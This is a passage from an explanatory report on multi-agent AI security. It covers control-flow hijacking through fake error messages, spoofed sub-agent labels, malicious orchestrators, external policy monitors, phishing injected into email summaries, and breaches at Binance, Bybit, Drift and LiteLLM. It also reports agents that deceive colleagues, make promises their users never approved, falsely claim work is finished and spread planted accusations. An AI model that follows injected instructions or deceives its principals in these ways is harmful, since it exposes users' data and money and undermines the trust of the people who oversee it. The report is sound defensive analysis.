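CaMeL, another design from 2025, also controls how a program uses data. According to Li and colleagues, it attaches fine-grained capabilities, which a custom Python interpreter enforces to restrict data and control flow. ACE checks information flow before the program starts, whereas an interpreter can enforce its rules as each step runs.

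### False reports from honest sub-agents

Li and colleagues note that most systems plan as they go, using the result of each step to choose the next. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) show how an attacker can exploit this even if every agent is honest. They call the attack control-flow hijacking because it changes the order in which the orchestrator calls its sub-agents.

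The attack imitates an error message. A user asks the system to show the contents of a file, and the orchestrator passes the job to a sub-agent that reads files. The file contains a false notice that the only way to view it is to run it as a program. The sub-agent reports this to the orchestrator as its result. The orchestrator is supposed to try another way when a step fails, so it tells a different sub-agent to run the file. The program gives the attacker remote control of the machine.

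Triedman and colleagues describe the sub-agent as a confused deputy. The orchestrator trusts its sub-agent's status report, which repeats text from a file of unknown origin that the orchestrator might distrust if it read the file directly.

They tested five set-ups from three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, using models from 2024. They wrote the false error in three styles and the user's request in two, and ran each combination ten times. In the main test, the system visited a malicious web page that led it to download and open a file. The attack succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the set-up. These averages are approximate, because four of the five are lower than the paper's figures for individual models imply. A plain average of those figures gives 49% to 77%. Both ranges are far above the 0% to 1% for conventional prompt injections in the same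 systems.

GPT-4o's refusals did little to protect the system. The GPT-4o systems never ran such a program when users directly asked them to, but they ran it 58% to 90% of the time when the request came as a false error on a web page. In some CrewAI runs, the code-writing sub-agent recognised the program as malicious and added warnings to it. But it reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code.

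ACE would block this route because its plan for displaying a file has no step for running one. It would also be unable to recover from a genuine error by trying something else.

Attackers can also use an uncompromised orchestrator to get around a company's access controls. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) gave an orchestrator one sub-agent that searched a staff database and another that sent emails. The database agent could read the private table containing social security numbers only when the user had the right privileges. The attacker lacked those privileges but planted text in the public table. When a privileged user later asked an innocent question, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent read the planted text. It then retrieved the social security numbers and got the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker.

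The two sub-agents didn't know about each other, which is supposed to limit the damage if one is compromised. The orchestrator knew about both and connected them. Naik and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the right address. Of the five models they tested, all except Claude Sonnet 4 were vulnerable to at least one version of the attack. Each model went through 3,000 runs, so a vulnerable model may not have failed often.

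Newer models are also misled by false claims that the work is finished. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, ran 1,080 attacks on a team of ten agents running on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. The plan was only text in a model's context, and no software enforced it. False completion signals made the team skip more than half of the planned steps in 81% to 86% of runs. Even without an attacker, an agent stopped early and treated the task as complete in 56 of 147 records of ordinary runs.

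Bappy and colleagues conclude that the system's structure matters more than the model, because the three models they tested had similar results. Their experiment kept the same structure throughout, so it shows that switching among these models wouldn't solve the problem, but it doesn't measure how much a better structure would help. ACE's results are more direct evidence of that.

### Sub-agents with trusted names

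An orchestrator often chooses a sub-agent by its label, which may name the underlying model and indicate whether it is a top model or a cheaper one, and whether it belongs to the same family as the orchestrator's. Mao, Qian and colleagues (*Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, 2026) tested what happens when these labels are false.

Their benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks. In each, an orchestrator has four sub-agents, one of which has a risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction or ignoring a danger. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so every change goes through a sub-agent that it authorized. Mao and colleagues tested 16 combinations of eight models and three harnesses, the software that runs the orchestrator and delivers the sub-agents' answers. They obtained 27,826 valid runs.

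In one run, the user wanted to free disk space with an add-on that would delete every cache directory. The orchestrator gave the job to a sub-agent falsely labelled as belonging to its own model family. The sub-agent that did belong to that family only inspected the add-on's script, and another sub-agent checked the work after the deletion.

The orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's answer in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with the labels reversed. The system's actions changed much less, with the risky answer determining the action in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. Mao and colleagues attribute the increase to the labels, but in their worked examples the models behind the sub-agents change along with the labels, so the labels may not explain all of it.

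On average across the 16 systems, the orchestrator still followed the risky advice in 72.0% of runs in which another sub-agent contradicted it. The paper lists 760 runs in which the risky sub-agent stayed in control after being contradicted. Often, no sub-agent objected. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents, 48.8% of tasks produced no evidence against any answer.

In tasks where all four sub-agents answered and evidence against an answer arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% of cases when the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards.

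Mao and colleagues tried three defences with one model, MiniMax-M3. They hid the labels, attested them (proved they were genuine) or required a check before any action. The following scores measure harm at the end of a run, and higher scores mean more harm.

| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels attested | Check before action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
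| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Hiding the labels was the most consistent defence across the study's eight measures, improving 20 of 24 results. For instance, it made orchestrators more alert to risk. But it reduced final harm in only one harness, so the evidence that it prevents damage is weak.

Attesting the labels increased the harm in all three harnesses, though only slightly in OpenClaw. Attestation shows that a sub-agent is the model named on its label, but that model can still follow poisoned instructions. Aura's signed identity cards have the same limit.

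### When the attacker controls the orchestrator

In all of these attacks, the orchestrator is honest but acts on bad information, so better information or a stricter plan can help. An attacker who controls the orchestrator doesn't need to mislead it.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on the orchestrator with attacks on its sub-agents in *MADBench*, a security benchmark for multi-agent debate. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. An orchestrator hands out the question, collects the final answers and decides what to tell the user. Liu and colleagues ran debates among five agents on 100 questions. They had three of the agents collude on a wrong answer and, in a separate test, added malicious instructions to the orchestrator's standing prompt. The table shows how often each attack turned a correct answer into a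 wrong one.

| What the attacker controlled | Model | Correct answers turned wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three of the five agents | GPT-4o | 28.3% |
| Three of the five agents | GPT-5 | 6.9% |
| Three of the five agents | GPT-6 Astra | 3.3% |
| The orchestrator | GPT-4o | 100% |

Although the colluding agents were a majority, their answer usually lost because the orchestrator weighed the evidence for each answer instead of counting votes. The malicious orchestrator ignored the agents and returned the wrong answer. In other versions of the test, the malicious orchestrator either had agents read forbidden files or made forbidden changes itself, and the rate of unauthorized actions was also 100%.

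These results were nearly inevitable, since the attack told the orchestrator to do these things and it had the power to do them. They show how much depends on the orchestrator, but they don't measure how easily an attacker can take it over. A newer model might refuse such instructions, but Liu and colleagues report this attack only for GPT-4o. Refusal wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the orchestrator's software or changed the model's tool calls in transit, as a hostile router could.

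An honest orchestrator can also make an unauthorized payment by following the advice of debating agents. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the user wanted only an address updated, but a file contained an injected instruction to read a bill. A single agent read the bill but didn't pay it. When five agents debated the task, two recommended payment at first, then all five did, and the orchestrator sent the money. The orchestrator could have prevented this by rejecting the bad advice, but that defense doesn't work if the orchestrator itself is malicious.

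Isolating the spokes doesn't protect against a malicious hub either. In the emailing task, the hub could steal data by requesting a different file from the drive app and giving the email app a different address. Both apps would comply without leaving their compartments, because the requests would be properly formatted and come from the component they're supposed to obey. The user's consent offers little protection, because the hub also generates the permission dialogs and controls when they include a warning. ACE depends in the same way on the software that holds the plan and carries data between the containers.

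### Checking actions outside the orchestrator

A company can limit what a malicious orchestrator does by checking its actions somewhere the orchestrator can't interfere. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that treats all agents as untrusted. FORGE intercepts each sensitive action before it takes effect and allows or blocks it according to written rules, without needing to determine the agent's motive.

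The rules can take into account everything that may have influenced an action. One of Palumbo and colleagues' examples, in logical notation, is

Deny(a) ← ExternalSend(a) ∧ Tainted(a) ∧ HasSecret(a)

This blocks any action *a* that sends something to an outsider and depends on both untrusted and secret material. As in Aura, anything derived from untrusted material is also labelled "tainted", even when it passes from one agent to another. FORGE determines what an action depends on from what each agent had received before it acted. An orchestrator therefore can't remove the label by rewording a stranger's message as its own instruction.

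In the emailing task, suppose the annual report is secret and John Doe is an outsider. The rule lets the orchestrator send the report if it has read nothing untrusted, but not if it has read a stranger's email. This would stop the theft, but it would also block some honest work, such as sending a confidential contract to a customer who asked for it by email. The company could add an exception for emails that a manager has approved. Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE was about as secure as information-flow control on the AgentDojo tests and completed substantially more of the users' tasks.

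FORGE moves trust from the orchestrator to the monitor that intercepts actions, the records of what influenced those actions, and the rules for which actions are allowed. The monitor has to run separately from the orchestrator, because the protection fails if the orchestrator can bypass the monitor or edit the records. The rules also have to match what the user wants, because FORGE will allow any harmful action they permit.

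Such a check could block some of a malicious orchestrator's attacks in MADBench, but not all of them. Each task comes with a list of the files that agents may read and the changes they may make, so a monitor with that list could block every other read or change. Outside a benchmark, someone would have to write the list, or derive it from the user's request before the orchestrator could alter it. The monitor wouldn't correct false answers given to the user, because they break no rule about files.

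In the invoice job, a monitor with a list of approved payees would stop a malicious orchestrator from paying anyone not on the list. The orchestrator could still pay the wrong approved supplier, or pay nobody and tell the employee that the invoice was settled. The employee would have to check the bank's own records to discover either.

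## Can a manipulated agent deceive its user or other agents?

A manipulated agent can deceive its user, the user's contacts and other agents by repeating an attacker's claim as its own. In the invoice job, an employee who opens the email about new bank details can see that it came from an unfamiliar address. If the agent reports only that the supplier has changed banks, the employee doesn't see the address and has to rely on the agent, which has probably been right many times before.

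Users can't judge an agent's reliability by its tone. According to *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), a model can sound confident and warm regardless of its competence.

 An agent can also mislead by omission, for example by leaving out the sender's address while reporting everything else correctly.

### Do users notice?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people ordinary work to do with an agent that the researchers had compromised. The nine scenarios included hiring, healthcare and software development. Participants had realistic materials, such as a working email program and a set of CVs, and the instructions didn't present the work as a security test. In five scenarios the attack corrupted what the agent read, in three it corrupted the agent's memory, and in one it corrupted the agent's tools. In the hiring scenario, for instance,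 a hidden note in a CV could bias the agent's recommendation.

Only 8.6% of participants, or about 26 people, noticed an attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly. Yet 75.3% felt confident they could recognise the risks of AI. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. Li, Dai and colleagues suggest that the experts focused on how the agent worked and paid too little attention to its output.

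The researchers attribute much of the problem to delegation. People may ask whether an unexpected email is safe, but once they have given an agent a job, they ask whether it is done. Concealment probably matters too. In one attack the researchers describe, a hijacked email agent sends out private data and deletes the evidence, leaving the user little to notice. Testing whether people believe the same false claim when it comes directly from a stranger would help separate the two explanations.

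Habitually sceptical participants perceived attacks at a 39.5% higher rate, but so few people noticed anything that this difference is uncertain. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent, apparently because users took them as a sign of openness. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the work and make the claim easy to check. Percentages from a single study are only a rough guide to how people would do with other agents and attacks.

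### False warnings and fake assistants

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) described how an email could put a phishing message into Gemini's summary of it. When the user asked for a summary, invisible instructions in the email made Gemini add a false warning about a stolen password, with a phone number to call. The email needed no link or attachment, so a filter that looks for those would find nothing. The warning appeared inside Google's interface, where a user could easily mistake it for a message from Google.

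Figueroa gave no success rate and rated the risk as moderate because the user still has to act on the warning. Google said nobody had used the trick in real attacks, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*.

An attacker can also replace the assistant. SquareX, a browser security company, built a malicious browser extension that covers the browser's AI panel with a copy. The copy uses a real language model, so most of its answers are ordinary. SecurityWeek reports that it alters its answer when the user asks for certain kinds of instructions. In one demonstration from SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing*, a user asks how to install a common program. The steps are correct except for one command, which gives the attacker control of the computer. In other scenarios, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI's shiny new Atlas browser might have some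 serious security shortcomings*, the attack sends the user to a phishing site or captures access tokens.

In this form of UI spoofing, a browser extension shows the user a fake copy of the agent's interface without manipulating the real agent. The user must first install the extension. SquareX demonstrated the attack on Perplexity's Comet and found it possible on Brave, Edge and Firefox. Its claim that users would believe the copy is a prediction rather than a measured result.

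### Phishing from the user's own account

In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) got an agent to send phishing emails to its user's family. They tested Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent came across the attacker's post on Reddit and followed a link to a malicious site, which presented the phishing email as a writing task. The agent then opened the user's Gmail account, found the contact "Mom" and sent the message.

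One version of the email asked for money and the other for credit card details. Each worked in all five of its trials. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%. The trials also began when the agent reached the malicious post, so they don't show how often an agent would find one. The researchers put the user's login details in the agent's standing instructions because the agent couldn't start from a browser that was already logged in. They had planned to test MultiOn, an agent that could, but the service had gone offline.

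Contacts have difficulty recognising these emails because the sender's address is genuine. Odd wording may not expose them either. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 participants rated how suspicious emails seemed, including phishing emails that a language model had personalised using public social media data. On average, they rated the personalised emails 0.36 points less suspicious than harmless ones. Participants who saw real phishing emails from an existing collection rated them 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless ones. An agent that can search the user's mailbox would have even better material for personalising a message.

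A false message from an agent can also spread quickly. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual machines, and had twenty researchers try to break them. One researcher posed as an agent's owner and told it about an invented threat from a named man. The agent emailed the accusation to its contacts and tried to post it on a social network for agents. Within minutes, several recipients asked the researcher about the message.

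An agent may deceive the people it deals with even when nobody has attacked it. In *Trilemma* (2026), personal agents built on nine models had to balance their users' interests, confidentiality and honesty while working with colleagues. All nine showed unsanctioned behaviour, such as deceiving colleagues or making promises their users hadn't approved. The agents' explanations sounded professional and the results usually suited the users, so the users had little reason to investigate.

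### Do models trust other agents too much?

Some models refuse a malicious command from a user but run it for another agent. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to get 18 models to install malware by putting the command in the user's prompt, hiding it in a document the agent retrieved, or having another agent pass it on. At least one attempt succeeded against 17 models when the command was in the prompt, 15 when it was in the document and all 18 when it came from another agent.

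The study classified a model as vulnerable after a single success, so those totals don't show the large differences between models. It tried six versions of the attack, each up to three times. The table shows how many versions worked.

| Model | From the user | From a document | From another agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
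| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All 18 models | about 74% | about 58% | about 81% |

The most resistant models lost most of their resistance when the request came from another agent, but DeepSeek-R1 was less vulnerable to another agent than to a user. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones.

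Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but their experiment doesn't isolate trust. In the prompts and documents, the command came with suspicious demands, such as ignoring prior knowledge or acting without permission, while the other agent passed on only the command. The receiving agent's standing instructions also stated that other agents would call on it to complete operations. A fairer comparison would have a user send the same bare command to an agent with the same instructions.

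Limiting the agent's tools had a clearer effect. When three of the models had only a tool for checking whether a network address responds, the attack through another agent failed because the receiving agent extracted the address and ignored the rest. But the attacks through prompts and documents still worked, and a more flexible file-search tool made all three models vulnerable to the attack through another agent again.

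Simulated conversations give some evidence that trust makes deception easier. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a simulated customer detected fewer lies when it started with more trust, although the other agent lied about as often. According to the paper, this result should not be used to estimate how people behave.

A manipulated agent may also spread the attack on its own initiative. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that agreed to write a "constitution" with a researcher, who could edit the document later. The researcher added instructions disguised as holidays. The agent followed them and, among other things, tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

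### Identity, evidence and permission

A message from another agent raises separate questions about who sent it, whether its claims are true and whether the user has authorized the action. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, built a testbed to separate these questions. Boots uses "synthetic social engineering" to mean deliberate deception that exploits an AI agent's responses to social cues, such as claims of authority, to divert it from its authorized goals. "Synthetic" refers to the recipient, so the sender can be a person. The term includes failed attempts and can overlap with prompt injection.

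In the testbed, a coordinating agent prepares a short brief with help from agents that research, verify and publish. Separate software holds the true records and the user's permissions. Every agent runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

In the main experiment, the coordinator first agreed to prepare a brief. A hostile agent then proposed releasing it outside the organisation, which the user hadn't authorised. The coordinator requested the release in 26 of 60 cases (43.3%). When the hostile agent cited the earlier agreement as a reason, it did so in 58 of 60 (96.7%). The coordinator's factual conclusions were correct and properly supported in both conditions, so checking the brief for errors wouldn't have exposed the problem.

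A claim of authority made no measured difference. With or without it, the coordinator never marked an unsupported fact as verified, and it requested the unauthorized action in all 60 cases. The test was unlikely to detect an effect, because the claim couldn't increase a request rate that was already 100%.

It is also unclear why citing an agreement had an effect. The appeal to the agreement replaced a sentence asking the coordinator to review the proposal on its merits, so removing that sentence may explain some of the increase. In another condition, with no earlier exchange, the coordinator requested the release in all 60 cases. The agreement may therefore have made the coordinator more careful, and the appeal may have removed that caution rather than created a sense of obligation. Boots warns that this last comparison changes more than the appeal, so it can't settle the question.

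### A correct refusal with a circular check

Two agents in *Agents of Chaos* resisted a deception but used a check that couldn't have detected a real account takeover. A researcher emailed the agents, Doug and Mira, which both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Writing from his own address, he claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents identified the email as social engineering and refused to comply. They then asked for confirmation on Discord, where they normally talked to Andy, even though the email had called that account compromised. Andy replied that he was still himself.

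That reply proved nothing, because a thief would have answered the same way. By Bayes' rule, the reply multiplies the odds that the account is stolen by

P(reply | stolen) / P(reply | genuine)

Both probabilities are close to 1, so the ratio is also close to 1 and the odds barely change. The agents treated their agreement as further reassurance, but both relied on the same account.

They also rejected the researcher's offers to prove his identity with a photograph or personal knowledge. This was reasonable, since he had chosen the tests himself, but it would have left a genuine owner with no way to regain their trust.

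Agents can help each other when they have different evidence. In another case, a researcher made similar requests about files to both agents, Doug and Mira. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the agents discussed the requests, Doug recognised the pattern and warned Mira, and they agreed to be more cautious.

### Are agents socially engineered in the way people are?

Deceptive social cues can change what agents do, much as they change what people do, so "social engineering" is a useful description of the attacks. Besides the results on earlier agreements, Boots cites experiments by Meincke and colleagues in which appeals to authority and commitment made models more likely to comply with objectionable requests.

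An agent that gives in to social pressure may not do so for the reasons a person would. Boots had no human comparison group and notes that the appeal may simply have worked as a stronger instruction. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that had published researchers' names without consent. One researcher rejected each attempt to make amends, and the agent offered larger concessions until it agreed to leave the server. This resembles guilt, but the researchers suggest that the behaviour came from training to be helpful and respond to distress, an explanation they didn't test.

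Other results fit the comparison with humans poorly. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 detected more phishing when the emails used authority and urgency, two standard ways to pressure people. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that the simplest malicious posts worked best, even though they gave the agent little reason to comply. They argue that most people would easily recognise such attacks.

The same study shows how hard it is to identify a cause. The agent gave away credit card details in all ten trials when it reached the malicious site through Reddit, but in none when the researchers gave it the site's address directly. They attribute the difference to trust in a well-known platform. But the Reddit post also contained instructions, so the agent may have been responding to those.

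### Sources, separate channels and permissions

Users can judge a claim better when they can see its source. Figueroa recommends visually separating an assistant's own text from material taken from a source. The claim about new bank details would then appear as a quotation beside the sender's address. Ordinary software should add the source label, because a manipulated model could write a false one. The labels also need testing with users, because warnings in the study by Li, Dai and colleagues often increased trust.

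In a separate experiment, Boots found that showing agents where claims came from increased unauthorized requests from 47.5% to 76.25% of 80 attacks. The reason is unclear, but knowing who made a claim doesn't give an agent permission to act on it. The rate fell to 15% when the agents were given trusted results from evidence checks and told to check their permissions, and they still completed all 80 harmless tasks. The experiment doesn't show which part of this defence mattered most.

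Source records can also help repair damage. In a follow-up, Boots's *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), agents repaired 36 of 63 dependent reports when the correction to a false source named those reports, compared with 16 of 63 when it didn't.

Verifying identity requires a channel that the suspected impostor doesn't control. In the false-alarm case, the researcher had impersonated the owner by changing a Discord display name. In an earlier test, the agent caught this trick in an existing channel by noticing that the account's permanent ID was different, but it was fooled in a new private channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions. That would expose a copied name but not a stolen account. To detect a stolen account, the agent would need to contact the owner another way, such as through a phone number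 recorded before the dispute.

An agent should treat a message from another agent as data, which may contain a useful request but can't grant permission. Software can enforce this by comparing each action with what the user has authorized. In Boots's experiments, such a check blocked every unauthorized request, including those that got past the other defences. Lupinacci and colleagues propose a similar layer that analyses tool calls before they run.

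Permission checks work less well against deceptive messages. An agent may be allowed to email the user's mother, and it is always allowed to reply to its user, so the check has to cover the message's content as well as its recipient.

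## What do the publicly known attacks show?

In four major incidents from 2025 and 2026, attackers relied on stolen credentials and a false display. There is no public evidence that a deceived model caused the losses, although one step of the Binance theft remains unexplained.

| Incident | What the attackers controlled | Whose authority they used | Loss | Part played by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
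| Binance, October 2026 | Engineers' computers and an internal AI tool | Binance's engineers | About $6.3 billion | The tool helped the attackers reach two computers |
| Bybit, February 2025 | The web page that displayed transfers for approval | Bybit's own signers | About $1.5 billion | None |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Access tokens held by a chat service | The service's customers | Data from hundreds of companies | The service was an AI product, but its model had no known role |
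| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Two releases of the software | Whoever installed them | An unknown number of credentials | The software relays model traffic, but the attack deceived no model |

### Binance

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, published its own findings on 3 November, five days after the theft. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives the fullest summary of them:

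1. In June, an engineer on the wallet team, Engineer A, clicked on a search advertisement and downloaded a malicious copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. By then the attackers had learned what Engineer A and the rest of the team did.
2. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a genuine recruitment site. A fictitious HR representative held the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos to build trust. At a later interview, Engineer B was told to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. Setting up the assignment ran malware that the computer's security software missed.
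3. On 20 October, the attackers used an internal AI tool from Engineer B's computer to compromise the computers of Engineer A and a third engineer, C. Engineer A's computer held a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.
4. On 29 October, the attackers logged on to Engineer C's computer, deployed a container with Engineer A's stolen credentials and ran a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets.

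Within four minutes, five internet-connected wallets had sent the attackers 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and transfers of other currencies followed. According to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story, the last unauthorized transfer came almost four hours after the first. Suspending withdrawals wasn't enough to stop the theft, and Binance had to devise new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorizations.

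The public account leaves out how the AI tool helped the attackers. The tool may have been able to run commands on colleagues' computers for anyone using Engineer B's login. That would make it a confused deputy, but the attackers wouldn't have needed to deceive a model. Alternatively, they may have used prompt injection or altered the tool's software, as the operator of a hostile router can alter tool calls. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits the first explanation well but doesn't rule out the others.

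Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the victim's AI tool was the only new part of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he says. The published timeline supports him on those steps, but it doesn't show that the attackers needed the tool, since attackers already inside a company often have other ways to reach colleagues' computers.

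Segal also calls this the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. There was at least one smaller precedent, in August 2025, when malware in Nx, a popular tool for building software, used AI assistants already installed on developers' computers to search for passwords and keys.

According to Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026), Binance's report does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft. The laundering was also fast enough to raise the question of whether an AI agent was responsible. The blockchain analysis company Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. But Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought ordinary automation with human oversight was more likely than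 an AI agent, as Greig reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026).

The FBI and the US Secret Service blame TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies it. The account of how the attack unfolded rests on separate evidence, mainly from the victim. Binance first traced the theft to one engineer's laptop, then found other points of entry. According to Greig, Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said publicly that the attackers had destroyed tools and traces as they went. The investigation continues, and an independent review could still change the account.

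The final loss is also uncertain. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, but Makhana Mornings cautions that frozen assets haven't necessarily been returned. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

Segal doubts that training would help employees recognise such interviews, because a real coding interview also asks people to download and run unfamiliar code. He recommends running such code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. This would protect the work computer even if the candidate suspected nothing. The same precaution suits coding agents, which also run unfamiliar code in normal use.

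Segal also points out that an employee who becomes suspicious of a fake job interview has to admit to job hunting on a company laptop to report it. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who makes such a report. He has no evidence that fear of punishment delayed a report at Binance.

### Bybit

Bybit, another cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 because its staff approved a harmful transaction. The money was in a cold wallet, one normally kept offline, and moving it required several people to sign. They signed through a web page run by another company, Safe.

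NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer. But the request they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet's smart contract, the blockchain program that governs its funds. The signatures were genuine, so the blockchain accepted them.

The attackers had altered Safe's page through a developer's computer. CryptoSlate's *Safe's internal investigation reveals developer's laptop breach led to Bybit hack* describes how a contaminated software project compromised that computer on 4 February. The attackers then used active access tokens for Safe's Amazon cloud account to bypass multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. So this attack also began with stolen credentials, although they belonged to Safe rather than the company that lost the money.

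The altered page behaved normally for everyone except Bybit, and even for Bybit it changed only the transaction the attackers were targeting. Ordinary use therefore gave no warning, and a brief test would have missed the attack, just as it would miss a hidden trigger in a router.

Requiring several signatures offered less protection than it seemed to. Suppose three signers each miss a fraud with probability 10%. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. But if all three rely on the same false page, their mistakes are not independent, and that probability can be close to the 10% for a single signer. An extra signer helps much more if they have a separate way to inspect the transaction.

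The evidence on the Bybit theft is unusually good. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* reports that the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, saved a copy of Safe's page with the malicious code on 19 February. A later copy, from after the theft, no longer contains the code. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) covers an interim report by the security company Sygnia, which also traced the attack to a Safe developer's machine. Safe's own investigation reached the same conclusion. The transaction is on a public blockchain, so anyone can compare what the signers approved with what they thought they were approving. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, the group the bureau later blamed for the Binance theft.

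The Bybit attack is the clearest large case of a false approval display, because the display was the decisive step and investigators could recover it. The attack involved no language model, but many agent systems also have a person approve actions from a description on a screen. An attacker who controlled that description could deceive the person in the same way.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is an AI chat service that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Companies using Drift could also connect it to their accounts at Salesforce, where many businesses keep sales and support records. For each connection, Drift stored an access token, which let it use the account without asking for a password again. Drift therefore held credentials for many companies' systems in one place.

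Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in August 2025 that attackers had used stolen Drift tokens to export data from Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. It estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected. The attackers searched the exported records for other credentials, such as cloud keys and passwords. They also used tokens from Drift's email integration to access a small number of Google Workspace accounts.

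Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, which found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where it kept its code, between March and June. The attackers later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens. Strong passwords and careful employees at the customers' companies would therefore not have prevented the theft. Salesforce received valid tokens from a service its customers had approved and, like the bank in the invoice job, couldn't tell who was using them.

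The loss was mainly data, and there is no reliable estimate of the financial cost. The theft could also affect systems outside Salesforce. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data, because people had included them in support messages. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Drift's chatbot had no known part in the theft. The attackers took the tokens from the systems behind it, so even a chatbot that refused every malicious request would not have protected the tokens. The incident matters for agents because an agent service that connects to its users' email, files and calendars collects the same kind of tokens. Keeping the tokens in one place did have an advantage, because it let Salesloft and Salesforce cut off the attackers' Salesforce access on 20 August by revoking all of Drift's tokens together.

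### LiteLLM

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the router software LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main download site for Python software. The malicious code collected cloud keys, passwords and other secrets from the computer it ran on and sent them to the attackers. Version 1.82.8 was worse because it ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

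An employee of FutureSearch, an AI research company, discovered the attack because a mistake in the malicious code made it keep starting copies of itself until the computer ran out of memory. An add-on for the coding tool Cursor had installed LiteLLM on the computer automatically. PyPI blocked the malicious versions within hours.

LiteLLM's maintainers traced the breach to Trivy, a security scanner they ran while preparing new releases. Attackers had compromised Trivy a few days earlier. Because the scanner had access to the release system, they could use it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Each program had been given its access legitimately, and each compromise let the attackers reach the next program.

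This differs from the malicious routers that Liu, Shou and colleagues found, because a company could avoid unknown resellers and run its own router, yet still install malware with an update. The attackers used the authority of whoever owned the credentials on the infected computer, which might include keys for several model providers, and didn't have to alter any tool calls.

Nobody has published a full count of the stolen credentials. Mercor, an AI recruiting company, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. LiteLLM's maintainers said users of the official container image were safe because the image used fixed versions of its components and didn't fetch the malicious releases.

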